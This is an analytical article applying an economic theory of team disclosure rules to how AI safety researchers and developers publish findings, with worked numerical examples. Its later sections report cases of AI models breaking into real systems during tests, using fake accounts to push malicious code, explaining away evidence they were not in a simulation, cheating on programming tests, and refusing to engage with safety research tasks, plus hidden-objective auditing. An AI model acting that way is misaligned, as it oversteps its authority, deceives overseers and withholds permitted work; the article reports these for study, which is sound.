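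The computer dealt the cards at random, so nobody could work for a better one, and the experiment did not test effort. Weak suspicion of silence could still reduce effort, because a researcher who loses little by staying silent about a poor result has less reason to work hard to avoid one.

Two experiments come closer to the question of effort. Koh, in *Shared Responsibilities for Inconvenient Information*, had groups of three choose between options that earned them money but harmed someone else. Participants could first find out for free how much harm each option would do. They were more likely to look when the group shared responsibility for looking than when the experimenter assigned it. But looking took no effort, and the groups had no findings to publish or conceal. Renes and Visser describe an experiment by Fehrler and Janas, who found that experts gathered information better when a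 decision maker consulted them individually, but combined it better when they decided as a group. Neither experiment varied who could release a result that the members had worked to produce, so the predictions about effort still rest on the mathematics alone.

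## How the rule changes the incentive to work

To study effort, Onuchic and Ramos add a stage before the disclosure decision. Each member secretly chooses to work or shirk, and working lowers member i's payoff by cᵢ > 0. The team then gets a result, whose probability depends on who worked. The disclosure decision follows as before, and the observer never learns who worked.

In this theoretical model, any combination of values can occur whatever the members do, so no result proves that somebody shirked. Effort never lowers anyone's chances of a good result, which excludes cases such as a researcher catching a colleague's AI model lying. The team always gets a result, so effort means improving that result rather than searching for evidence that may not exist.

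The members agree on a decision rule before they start and keep to it. They cannot agree in advance which results to publish, because a result's effect on someone's reputation is hard to measure and so hard to write into a contract. The question is which rule they should choose to get everyone to work.

### What a shirker gains and loses

Suppose two safety researchers, Maya and Tom, are writing a joint report on a new model. Maya tests whether the model deceives its users, and Tom tests its safeguards against misuse. They publish both halves or neither, and outsiders judge each author by that author's half. The outsiders expect both of them to work, but Maya is thinking of shirking.

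If she shirks, the observer does not notice, so the observer's estimate of her after silence, bᵢ, stays the same. She and Tom also have no reason to vote differently, because each still compares the value of the result with the same estimate. Shirking therefore changes only how likely each result is.

If Maya works, the observer's beliefs are right on average. Her expected reputation is then her average outcome value when everyone works, E[vᵢ | all work], however much the team hides. If she shirks, the observer's beliefs are right about published results but not about silence, because bᵢ is the average of the results that the team would hide if she had worked. Her expected reputation is

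E[vᵢ | i shirks] + P(silence | i shirks) × ( bᵢ − E[vᵢ | silence, i shirks] ).

The term in brackets is the observer's mistake, which is the estimate Maya receives minus the true average of her hidden results. Subtracting this whole expression from E[vᵢ | all work] gives the benefit of working. Maya works if the benefit at least covers her cost:

( E[vᵢ | all work] − E[vᵢ | i shirks] ) + P(silence | i shirks) × ( E[vᵢ | silence, i shirks] − bᵢ ) ≥ cᵢ.

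Lemma 3 in Onuchic and Ramos splits the incentive to work into two parts. The first is the direct gain, which is how much Maya's effort raises her own average outcome value. The second is what they call misattributed blame. If a shirker's hidden results are better than the observer assumes, the shirker gets too much blame for silence, which is an extra reason to work. If the hidden results are worse, the shirker gets too little blame, and the incentive to work is smaller than the direct gain. Under full disclosure the second part is zero.

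The formula resembles one from the economics of ownership. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart showed in 1986 that a business partner's incentive to invest depends on both the investment's direct benefit and its effect on later choices by whoever controls the shared assets. In the theory of teams, control over what the team publishes replaces control over assets.

### Work that helps oneself and work that helps colleagues

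Onuchic and Ramos compare rules by the costs at which everyone is willing to work. Rule A dominates rule B if full effort is possible in equilibrium under A at every combination of costs where it is possible under B. The dominance is strict if full effort is also possible under A at some combination where it is not possible under B.

Their Proposition 2 covers two kinds of effort. Self-improving effort raises only the worker's own outcome value, as when Maya reruns her tests. Team-improving effort raises only the colleagues' outcome values, as when Maya checks Tom's code. The economists Yeon-Koo Che and Donald Hausch made a similar distinction in 1999 between selfish and cooperative investments.

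If effort is purely self-improving, the unilateral rule dominates every other rule. Suppose the team hides some results and Maya shirks. Her results get worse, including the hidden ones, but the observer still judges her silence as if she had worked, so not disclosing them conceals some of the damage from shirking. The unilateral rule prevents this by guaranteeing full disclosure.

If effort is purely team-improving, the consensus rule strictly dominates every rule that lets some member disclose alone. Under the consensus rule, Tom vetoes the report when his half is bad, even if Maya's is excellent. If she does not check his code, his half is more likely to be bad, and he blocks more of her good work. The observer, who thinks she did check it, underestimates how much of her good work is hidden and blames her too much when no report is released. Maya can avoid this by checking Tom's code.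 In their slides, Onuchic and Ramos explain this in terms of externalities, saying that the veto makes members consider how their effort benefits their colleagues.

A member who can disclose alone will not put any effort into helping a colleague. That member publishes anything better than the worst possible result, so their expected reputation equals their average outcome value, which helping a colleague does not change. The leader would not work for the same reason, so the consensus rule also beats the leader rule here.

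Onuchic and Ramos connect the two rules to two styles of management. Some firms practise "radical transparency" and hold each person to account for their part in a failure. Others avoid the "blame game", and many technology companies hold blameless postmortems, which are reviews that look for the causes of a failure but not for a culprit. The theory predicts that radical transparency motivates people who work mostly for their own results, while avoiding blame motivates people who mostly help each other. Onuchic and Ramos acknowledge that this would be difficult to test on real firms, because a firm's culture and the benefits of work to colleagues are both hard to measure.

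### An example with numbers

The following calculation applies Lemma 3 to Maya and Tom and does not come from the paper. Each half of their report is either good, with an outcome value of 1 for its author, or bad, with a value of 0. If both work, each half is good with probability p = 0.6, independently of the other.

With only two possible values, the votes are easy to predict. The observer's estimate after silence must lie between 0 and 1, so nobody can lose by supporting disclosure when their own half is good and opposing it when it is bad. In their August 2023 draft, Onuchic and Ramos show that this strategy is weakly dominant, meaning it never does worse than any other way of voting.

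Under the consensus rule, Maya and Tom publish only if both halves are good, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. They are silent with probability 0.64. Maya's half is good and Tom's is bad with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the observer's estimate of Maya after silence is

0.24 ÷ 0.64 = 0.375.

Her expected reputation if both work is 0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.375 = 0.6, which equals her average outcome value, as it should.

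Suppose effort is self-improving, and shirking lowers the chance that Maya's own half is good from 0.6 to 0.4. If she shirks, the chance of publication falls to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and her expected reputation falls to 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.375 = 0.525. Working therefore raises her expected reputation by 0.6 − 0.525 = 0.075. Under the unilateral rule, the observer always learns the result, so working raises it by the full 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. The veto removes more than half of her incentive because, if she shirked, the observer would still estimate her hidden results at 0.375, when they would be worth only 0.21 on average.

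Now suppose effort is team-improving, and Maya's shirking lowers the chance that Tom's half is good from 0.6 to 0.4. Under the consensus rule, the chance of publication again falls to 0.24, so working is again worth 0.075 to her. This time she gains nothing directly, and the whole incentive comes from misattributed blame, because if she shirked, her hidden results would be worth 0.47 on average but the observer would credit her with only 0.375. Under the unilateral rule, working is worth nothing to her.

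The same method gives the incentives under other rules. For the leader rule, the table is based on the assumption that the leader hides every result in which their own half is bad.

| Rule | Incentive if effort is self-improving | Incentive if effort is team-improving |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | 0.20 | 0 |
| Coin toss when they disagree | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Consensus | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Leader rule, for the leader | 0.20 | 0 |
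| Leader rule, for the other member | 0.12 | 0 |

In this example, the other member gains nothing from helping the leader. The observer learns nothing about that member's half from silence, so the observer's estimate of it after silence is 0.6, the same as its average value when the leader publishes. The other member therefore doesn't care how often the leader publishes.

### How much the work must help colleagues

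Most work helps both the worker and their colleagues. Suppose Maya's shirking reduces by *a* the chance that her own half is good, and by *g* the chance that Tom's half is good. Under the unilateral rule, working is worth *a* to her.

Under the consensus rule, Maya's reputation is 1 if they publish and the observer's estimate if they do not. For any p, that estimate is

p(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p²) = p ÷ (1 + p),

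so publication is worth 1 − p/(1 + p) = 1/(1 + p) more to her than silence. Her work raises the chance of publication from (p − a)(p − g) to p², an increase of p(a + g) − ag. Multiplying the two gives her incentive:

[ p(a + g) − ag ] ÷ (1 + p).

The consensus rule gives the stronger incentive if this is greater than a. Multiplying both sides by 1 + p and cancelling pa from each leaves the condition

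g(p − a) > a.

Since p − a is less than 1, Tom must gain more from Maya's work than she does. If her work helps them equally, the unilateral rule is better. With p = 0.6, the gap has to be wide:

| Gain to the worker's own chance (a) | Colleague's gain above which consensus is better (g) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 |

Once Maya's own gain reaches 0.225, the consensus rule cannot be better, because her work would have to raise Tom's chance by at least 0.6, which is his entire chance.

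The advantage of the consensus rule also depends on the team usually succeeding. With p = 0.9, the consensus rule can be better than the unilateral rule for values of a up to about 0.43, but with p = 0.3, only up to about 0.07. If good results are rare, Maya will probably lack a good half to publish or Tom will have a bad half to hide, so helping him seldom gets anything published. A consensus rule is therefore a poor choice for a safety team whose projects usually disappoint, at least if its members' results are independent.

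Onuchic and Ramos give a similar threshold result in Proposition 3, without assuming independence or two possible values. They mix two environments that have the same odds when everyone works and differ only in what happens when somebody shirks. The first environment has weight α, and effort in it is purely self-improving. The unilateral rule dominates every other rule if and only if α is at or above a threshold. If effort in the first environment is purely team-improving instead, the consensus rule strictly dominates the unilateral rule when α is above a threshold.

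In the example with p = 0.6, suppose that Maya does not know which half her shirking would damage. Shirking lowers her own chance from 0.6 to 0.4 with probability α, and otherwise lowers Tom's by the same amount. Working is worth 0.20 × α under the unilateral rule and 0.075 under the consensus rule, so the unilateral rule gives her a stronger incentive to work if α is above 0.375.

### Work on something shared

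Effort can also make the members' results more alike. Maya and Tom might build one testing tool they both rely on, so the two halves of the report are usually either both good or both bad. By Proposition 4, if effort aligns the members' results strongly enough, the unilateral rule is strictly worse than every rule under which nobody can disclose alone. Onuchic and Ramos assume here that the shared part of the work also improves the results overall.

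For a numerical illustration, suppose the odds are as follows:

| Result | If both work | If Maya shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves good | 69% | 25% |
| Only Maya's half good | 5% | 25% |
| Only Tom's half good | 5% | 25% |
| Both halves bad | 21% | 25% |

Maya's half is good 74% of the time if she works and 50% if she shirks, so working is worth 0.24 to her under the unilateral rule. Under the consensus rule, the observer knows that a team that doesn't publish has usually failed at both halves, so the observer's estimate of Maya falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.31 = 0.16 when her team is silent. If she shirks, the team publishes 25% of the time, and her expected reputation is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.37. Her expected reputation if she works is 0.74, so working is worth 0.74 − 0.37 = 0.37 to her.

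The extra incentive arises because the observer takes silence to mean that both halves failed. This is nearly right if both researchers work. If Maya shirks, the shared tool never gets built, so the two halves succeed or fail independently. A quarter of the time, her half is good but Tom blocks it, and the observer still assumes that both halves failed.

If members' interests coincide completely regardless of what they do, the decision rule makes no difference. Proposition 4 concerns a team whose interests coincide because its members worked, and would no longer coincide if one of them shirked.

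### Rules between the extremes

Neither the unilateral rule nor the consensus rule is always best. Onuchic and Ramos look for the best rule in a symmetric team of two, where each member's value is either high or low and the rule treats both members alike. The possible rules then differ only in the probability of disclosure when exactly one member is in favour, which is 1 under the unilateral rule and 0 under the consensus rule.

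The answer, in Proposition 6, depends on two features of the odds:

- σ is the chance that Maya has the good half when exactly one half is good.
- ρ is the probability that both halves are bad, divided by the probability that exactly one is good.

σ and ρ each have one value if both members work and another if Maya shirks. The amount by which her work raises σ measures how self-improving her effort is, meaning how much it tilts the odds in her own favour. The amount by which it raises ρ measures how far her effort aligns the members' results, meaning how much it raises the odds that they fail together rather than separately. If the odds when both work are held fixed, the best chance of disclosure never falls as effort becomes more self-improving, and never rises as effort does more to align results.

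If effort lowers ρ, the best rule is always one of the two extremes. This includes every case in which the members' results are independent, where the condition in Proposition 6 reduces to g(p − a) > a. This is why a coin toss was never the best choice in the first example.

If effort raises ρ, the best rule may lie between the unilateral and consensus rules. Suppose that if Maya and Tom both work, both halves are good 60% of the time, both are bad 20% of the time, and each has the only good half 10% of the time. If Maya shirks, both halves are good 40% of the time and both are bad 20%, while she has the only good half 15% of the time and Tom has it 25%. Working is worth 0.150 to her under either rule, and slightly more, 0.158, if they toss a coin when they disagree. The best possible rule discloses about 59% of the time when only one is in favour, and does hardly better than the coin.

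Rules between unilateral and consensus disclosure matter more in larger teams. Onuchic and Ramos simulate a team of ten in which disclosure requires K supporters. With some probability all ten members get the same result, and otherwise each member's result is independent. The best K rises as effort does more to align the members' results and falls as effort does more to improve a member's own result.

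Their formulas also give the size of the incentive for each K. The next table shows a new calculation for a setting like theirs, with ten members. Half the time, all members have the same value, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The rest of the time, each member has a 60% chance of a good value if everyone works. The calculation covers three cases in which one member shirks: the chance falls to 50% for the other nine members, for all ten, or for the shirker alone.

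| Supporters needed, out of ten | Effort helps only the nine colleagues | Effort helps all ten equally | Effort helps only the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unilateral rule) | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.063 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.074 | 0.044 |
| 6 | 0.049 | 0.071 | 0.034 |
| 8 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| 10 (consensus rule) | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Even when a member's effort helps only colleagues, the best rule requires six supporters, and a rule requiring ten leaves almost no incentive to work. When members do not all share one value, nine colleagues all get good results only about 1% of the time, even if everyone works. Under the ten-supporter rule, somebody will therefore almost certainly object, so one person's help makes little difference. When six supporters are enough, the vote is often close enough for that help to change the outcome.

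Work that helps everyone equally favoured the unilateral rule in the independent example with two people, but in the larger team it favours requiring five supporters, because each member's work now improves nine other people's results.

This is consistent with Proposition 2, which ranks the consensus rule above rules that let some member disclose alone but does not compare it with a rule that requires five or six supporters. For a team of ten whose members mostly help each other, the case for requiring some agreement is much stronger than the case for giving everyone a veto.

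### What dominance leaves open

A dominant rule makes full effort possible but does not guarantee it. Onuchic and Ramos ask only whether there is some equilibrium in which everyone works, and there may be another in which nobody does. In the first example, suppose effort is team-improving and the team uses the consensus rule. If Tom works, Maya's work is worth 0.075 to her. If Tom shirks, her own half is less likely to be good, so she has less to gain from avoiding his veto. If the observer also expects both to shirk, her work is worth only about 0.057. If working subtracts 0.065 from each one's payoff, they may both work or both shirk, depending on what everyone expects.

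The comparison also considers only whether every member would work, so a rule under which nine members out of ten would work ranks no higher than one under which none would. Some pairs of rules cannot be ranked, because one gives a stronger incentive to some members and the other gives a stronger incentive to the rest. Onuchic and Ramos therefore turn to symmetric teams when they look for a single best rule.

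The unilateral rule's advantage also depends on how the observer interprets silence. If the observer is suspicious enough of it, full disclosure is an equilibrium under every rule. In that equilibrium, Maya and Tom would publish everything even though each could veto publication, and self-improving work would be worth 0.20 to Maya, the same as under the unilateral rule. Proposition 2 therefore shows only that no other rule can do better than the unilateral rule.

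Onuchic and Ramos can show that the unilateral rule is strictly better only if they can rule out such extreme suspicion as not credible. Under their Theorem 2, they can do this for the consensus rule but not for a rule that requires five supporters in a team of ten, so the unilateral rule has no strict advantage over the five-supporter rule.

Even without this step, the consensus rule gives members a strictly stronger incentive for team-improving effort, because a member who can disclose alone never has a reason to do such work. But this holds only if the team sometimes stays silent. If the observer's suspicion forced Maya and Tom to publish everything, Maya would have no reason to check Tom's code under the consensus rule either.

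Real observers seem to be far less suspicious than that. Suppose the observer of Maya and Tom were as generous as the evaluators in Avoyan and Onuchic's card game, and valued Maya at 0.34 after silence under the unilateral rule and 0.38 under the consensus rule. Self-improving work would then be worth about 0.17 to her under the unilateral rule, instead of 0.20, and about 0.074 under the consensus rule, almost the same as before. Team-improving work would also be worth about 0.074 under the consensus rule. Under the unilateral rule, its value would be slightly negative, since a bad half from Tom would help her hide a bad half of her own. The two rules would still rank the same way in this example, even though the observer would be much less suspicious of silence than the theory requires.

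## Whether finding a problem helps or harms colleagues

In the example of Maya and Tom, the consensus rule gave Maya the stronger incentive only when her work helped Tom considerably more than it helped her. Some safety work is like that, but work that produces bad news about something a colleague has built harms that colleague.

### Five kinds of safety work

The table sorts safety work by whose reputation gains or suffers when it succeeds. Red-teaming means attacking a system to expose its weaknesses.

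| Kind of work | Finder | Developer | Rule the theory favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming a colleague's model | Gains | Loses | Unilateral, by calculation rather than by theorem |
| Testing a rival's model | Gains, and the finder's employer may too | Loses | Unilateral, for the same reason |
| Building shared evaluation tools | Gains | Gains | A rule that requires some agreement |
| Investigating an incident jointly | Gains or loses, depending on the cause | Gains or loses, depending on the cause | Unilateral, or separate reports |
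| Developing a fix alongside the finding | Gains | Loses by the fault, gains by the fix | Consensus, if the fix helps the developer enough |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published an example of red-teaming between colleagues. In October 2025 it released a report that put the risk of sabotage by its own models at very low but not negligible. Anthropic had an internal stress-testing team and METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, review the report. Both saw extra evidence and endorsed the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments. Reviewers in that position get credit for raising doubts, which harms the colleagues who wrote the report.

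A team can avoid this conflict by planting the fault itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and studied how well auditors could investigate it. A successful audit embarrasses nobody, because the people who trained the model meant it to be flawed. A team like this could give every member a veto over release and lose little, but its findings are about an artificial flaw, not a product that people use.

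The conflict is greater when researchers test a rival's model, because their employer may gain customers if the results embarrass the rival. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results at the same time. OpenAI (2025) reported that the Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them. The Claude models were worse than OpenAI's o3 at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including drug synthesis.

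Each company therefore stood to gain as well as lose from the exchange. Bundling good and bad news can make publication acceptable to both sides, even if either could block it. It would be harder to agree to publish a single result that damaged one company.

Shared tools come closest to what the theory describes as work that aligns the members' results. Anthropic's Petri, for example, is a free tool in which AI agents create test situations for other models. If it works, everyone who built it or uses it benefits. But a tool's release can also include findings that may embarrass developers. Anthropic published the second version of Petri in January 2026 together with test results for recent models.

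Nobody knows at the start of a joint investigation whose failings it will reveal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered in July 2026 that models in one of its cybersecurity exercises had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also blamed itself, because its staff had left internet access open on purpose, had no monitoring designed for watching the exercise live, and had misconfigured the task in some runs.

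Further investigation can change who gets blamed for a problem. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three other incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests built by a partner company. Anthropic at first called them closer to operational failures, because a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. By September, further experiments had led Anthropic to conclude that the models were also at fault, because they had pursued their tasks recklessly and explained away evidence that the systems were real. This shifted some of the blame from the partner to the people who trained the models.

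AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the AISI incident on 23 October 2026. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that the two organisations disagreed about why newer models behaved better, which could be due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being tested. If they had needed each other's consent to a single report, they might well have left that disagreement out.

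A problem that is bad news for a developer can become good news if researchers also find a fix. In October 2025, Anthropic published a method called inoculation prompting, which addresses a model's tendency to cheat on programming tests. Researchers train the model on examples of cheating with prompts that ask it to cheat, and it then does not learn to cheat when nobody asks. The method brings the researchers credit and gives developers a better way to train their models.

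### When the search harms a colleague

When a researcher red-teams a colleague's model and catches it deceiving its users, the damaging finding makes that colleague, the developer, more likely to use a veto. Onuchic and Ramos's rankings of the rules do not cover this case, because they assume that effort never makes a colleague's result worse.

Lemma 3, which splits the incentive to work into a direct gain and misattributed blame, still applies because it holds whether a colleague's odds rise or fall. The calculations below, which are not from the paper, use the lemma to extend the example of Maya and Tom.

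Suppose that if the researcher searches, the result has a 0.6 probability of being good for the researcher and, independently, the same probability of being good for the developer. If the researcher shirks, the researcher's probability falls to 0.4 but the developer's rises to 0.8, because faults rarely cause embarrassment when nobody looks for them. The observer expects a search, so after silence under the consensus rule, the observer still estimates a 0.375 probability that the result was good for the researcher, as before.

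A researcher who shirks gets a result that both members want to publish with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The researcher's expected reputation is then

0.32 + 0.68 × 0.375 = 0.575,

compared with 0.6 for a researcher who searches. Searching is therefore worth only 0.025 under the consensus rule. Under the unilateral rule it is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20, eight times as much.

| Developer's chance if the researcher shirks | Incentive to search, unilateral rule | Incentive to search, consensus rule |
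|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (searching does no harm) | 0.20 | 0.075 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0 |

If the search cuts the developer's chance from 0.9 to 0.6, the veto removes the researcher's whole incentive to search, because the extra vetoes exactly offset the gain from better results. If the search cuts the chance below 0.6, the researcher does better not to search.

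In this example, the consensus rule gives the stronger incentive only if g(p − a) > a, where *a* is the worker's own gain and *g* is the colleague's. If finding a problem harms the colleague, *g* is negative and the condition fails, however large the harm.

The ranking also holds if observers are as trusting as the evaluators in Avoyan and Onuchic's card game. Searching is then worth about 0.21 under the unilateral rule and 0.025 under the consensus rule.

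Assuming that the two members' results are independent probably makes the consensus rule look better than it is, because a fault that makes the researcher look good tends to make the developer look bad. Suppose the researcher's and developer's chances of a good result are still 0.6 and 0.6 with a search, and 0.4 and 0.8 without one, but their results are as opposed as those chances allow. Both then have a good result 20% of the time whether or not the researcher searches. Under the consensus rule, the search doesn't affect how often the team publishes, so it is worth nothing.

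In the extreme case, one member's good news is always the other's bad news. Suppose a search either finds a fault, which is good for the researcher and bad for the developer, or clears the model, which is the reverse. Searching properly raises the chance of finding a fault from 0.4 to 0.6. The consensus rule then hides every result, so the observer's estimate of the researcher stays at 0.6 whatever the researcher does. In the terms of Lemma 3, misattributed blame of −0.20 cancels the direct gain of 0.20, so the researcher has no incentive to search properly. The unilateral rule hides nothing, so searching properly is worth the full 0.20.

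With these numbers, it is also doubtful that the two members would choose the better rule. Onuchic and Ramos assume that members agree on a rule that gets everyone to work. Here the developer's average result is worth 0.6 if the researcher searches and 0.8 if not, so the developer has a reason to prefer a veto, which discourages the search.

### Finding, fixing and presenting

A researcher who can publish alone has no career reason to help the developer fix anything. The best argument for a veto is therefore that it may lead researchers to produce findings that come with fixes.

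Suppose the researcher has two tasks. Searching raises the researcher's own chance of a good result by 0.2 and lowers the developer's by 0.2, as before. The other task, such as adding a fix, makes the result more acceptable to the developer and raises the developer's chance by 0.2. If the researcher does both, each member's chance is 0.6, and the observer expects this.

| What the researcher does | Expected reputation, unilateral rule | Expected reputation, consensus rule |
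|---|---|---|
| Searches and makes the result acceptable | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| Only searches | 0.60 | 0.525 |
| Only makes the result acceptable | 0.40 | 0.575 |
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.525 |

Under the consensus rule, a researcher who searches for a fault without developing a remedy gets 0.525, the same as for doing neither. Adding the remedy raises this to 0.6. Under the unilateral rule, the remedy adds nothing, so a researcher who cares only about reputation would publish the fault and leave the remedy to others. If attackers could exploit the fault in the meantime, the public might prefer the consensus rule's veto.

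But the veto rewards making the result acceptable more than it rewards searching. If the effort for each task lowers the researcher's utility by 0.04, the best choice under the consensus rule is to skip the search and only make the result acceptable, even after the observer learns to expect this. Under the unilateral rule, the researcher would only search.

Repairing a fault can make a result acceptable, but so can making the fault look smaller. Spin alone would achieve nothing in the model, because the observer understands every published result perfectly. But a researcher can still change the results themselves by choosing gentler tests, studying an AI model that the company is about to replace, or waiting until its successor is ready. All of these raise the developer's outcome value, and nothing in the calculation distinguishes them from a repair.

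Real publications are hard to classify for the same reason. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when it published its half of the joint exercise on 27 August 2025. It acknowledged that Anthropic's tests had found room for improvement in its older models, and it described GPT-5's progress on resisting misuse and reducing sycophancy, the habit of flattering users. Users gained from the improvements, and OpenAI gained from announcing them together with the faults.

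Someone with a veto might also insist on better evidence, which would make the published findings more reliable. But a veto holder has little reason to question errors that favour them. Anthropic now regrets its first account of the break-ins, which relied too heavily on the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation. That account was favourable to the people who had trained the models, so they probably would not have used a veto to correct it.

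A veto might also push developers to fix problems early, so that they have a joint success to announce. The theory gives this argument less support, because developers have a stronger reason to make repairs when they fear exposure. An early repair that does not affect the researcher is self-improving effort, which the unilateral rule rewards more than the consensus rule does. The gap widens if the repair leaves the researcher with less to find. For example, a repair that raises the developer's chance from 0.4 to 0.6 but cuts the researcher's from 0.8 to 0.6 is worth 0.20 to the developer under the unilateral rule and only 0.025 under the consensus rule.

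The veto does encourage a developer to help the researcher in other ways, such as explaining how its AI system works. The unilateral rule does not reward this team-improving effort. A developer with a veto also has less to fear from giving the researcher access, although the theoretical model does not include access.

All these calculations assume that publishing a fault lowers the developer's standing, but being open about it might raise that standing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that after Anthropic disclosed the break-ins, its evaluation partner Irregular praised its "collaboration and transparency". This is weak evidence, because Irregular does business with Anthropic and was investigating the same incidents.

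Credit for candour changes a developer's vote only if it exceeds what the developer would gain by silence. In the example, a developer with a bad result is worth 0 if the team publishes and 0.375 if it does not, so the credit must exceed 0.375. A company may get that much credit more easily than the person responsible for the fault. In the workplace experiment by Sloof and colleagues, managers punished a team less in total when a worker made an admission, but that worker received most of the punishment.

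### A search that finds nothing

Onuchic and Ramos assume that the team always has a result to publish or conceal. A search that finds no fault produces such a result if outsiders can check what the researcher did. That result clears the developer but may do little for the researcher. A researcher with a veto could therefore block its publication, just as the developer could block publication of a fault.

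If a search can only find a fault or clear the model, neither result is published under the consensus rule, as in the extreme case above. Outsiders learn more if the developer decides alone, because the developer publishes every clean result. An observer who knows that a search took place can then infer from silence that it found a fault. The researcher gets credit for the fault, and searching is again worth 0.20. But the details stay hidden, and people in the laboratory were less suspicious of silence than this inference requires.

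A null result is also easy to produce by not looking hard, so outsiders need to know how thorough the search was. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins and found three incidents. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which came to light while staff were assembling material for METR. Anthropic then ran a first check on about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This second search found the four known incidents again but no others as severe. Its null result is more convincing than one from the first scan would have been, because it covered far more transcripts and detected the incidents already known.

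Even a thorough search can miss serious problems. Anthropic says its tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as Mythos 5's. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two Claude models frequently refused to engage with the research tasks, so it is unclear how those models would have behaved if they had taken part.

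One way to make a null result valuable to the researcher is to test the method on planted faults first. In January 2026, Anthropic published a test of whether its auditing methods could catch models that it had trained to sabotage the company openly. If a method catches planted faults, outsiders have reason to trust a null result from it on a real product. That result then reflects well on both the researcher and the developer, so neither has much reason to block its release.

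### A finding that damages everyone

Some findings are bad enough to hurt everyone at the company, including the researcher who made them. Future employers may not distinguish carefully between people who built an unsafe system and people who worked on safety at the same company. Avoyan and Onuchic's evaluators blamed group members for silence even when those members had almost no say.

If searching cuts both the researcher's and the developer's chance of a good result from 0.8 to 0.6, it lowers the researcher's expected reputation by 0.20 under the unilateral rule and by 0.175 under the consensus rule. A researcher who cares only about reputation therefore has no reason to search under either rule.

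The unilateral rule also does not ensure that the team publishes such a finding after someone discovers it by accident, because nobody on the team wants to publish it. If observers judge silence as generously as those in the laboratory did, the team could benefit from keeping quiet.

A right to publish alone therefore helps only if someone on the team values publication for another reason. Under the policy interpretation of the theory, this could be a researcher who wants regulators to act and accepts the personal harm. A company could also involve someone whose reputation does not depend on its own. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four break-ins independently, with access to employees, who may share confidential information, and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR's investigators would gain from a finding that would hurt everyone at Anthropic.

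## What other economic theories say about searching for evidence

In the theory of team disclosure, a team always has a result, and effort improves it. But a researcher looking for a fault may have nothing to show until the search succeeds, and the search may only uncover an existing fault. Onuchic and Ramos distinguish their question from the question of how people acquire evidence, which economists have studied since at least the 1980s. Theories of evidence acquisition sometimes favour different rules.

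### Improving a result and acquiring evidence

Suppose the researcher has built a method for detecting deception and could try it on the developer's new model. The trial would show how good the method is and how honest the model is. The method's quality is equally likely to be worth 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 to the researcher, and the model's honesty is independently equally likely to be worth 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 to the developer. The trial cannot change either value. It yields usable evidence 60% of the time. Outsiders expect the researcher to run it but cannot tell whether they have.

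If the researcher alone decides what to publish, outsiders who hear nothing have two explanations. There is a 40% chance that the trial yielded no evidence, in which case the method is worth 3 on average. There is a 24% chance that it yielded a 1 or a 2, which the researcher hid. Their estimate of the method is therefore

(0.40 × 3 + 0.24 × 1.5) ÷ 0.64 = 2.44.

Outsiders do not assume the worst because, as Dye pointed out, the researcher may have nothing to show. Their estimate is the same as under the consensus rule in the earlier example with 25 possible results, so a 40% chance that no evidence exists protects the researcher as much as a 40% chance of a veto.

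A researcher who runs the trial can expect a reputation of 3, because outsiders are right on average. One who skips it gets 2.44 for certain, so running it is worth 0.56. The same calculation for other rules gives:

| Who controls publication | Estimate of the researcher after silence | Value of running the trial |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher alone (leader rule) | 2.44 | 0.56 |
| Either of them (unilateral rule) | 2.71 | 0.29 |
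| Both must agree (consensus rule) | 2.72 | 0.28 |
| Nobody, since every result must come out | 3 | 0 |

The veto halves the researcher's incentive to run a trial, but so does giving the developer an equal right to publish. Under the unilateral rule, the developer can release a trial that makes the model look good and the researcher's method look bad. The researcher then has fewer chances to hide a bad result, so outsiders have less reason to suspect that silence conceals one, and the researcher loses less by skipping the trial.

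If the two values always added up to 6, as in the earlier example of complete conflict, the trial would be worth nothing to the researcher under either the unilateral or consensus rule, but it would still be worth 0.56 if the researcher decided alone.

Most real searches both reveal and improve. Catching a subtle deception takes skill, so searching harder may make a researcher look more talented, as in the earlier calculations. Running a standard test on a finished model is more like the trial described here.

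### A duty to publish every result

The last row of the table contains an old argument against compulsory disclosure. *Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012) gives a simple version, in which someone who wants to look good decides how hard to investigate and then whether to show the evidence.

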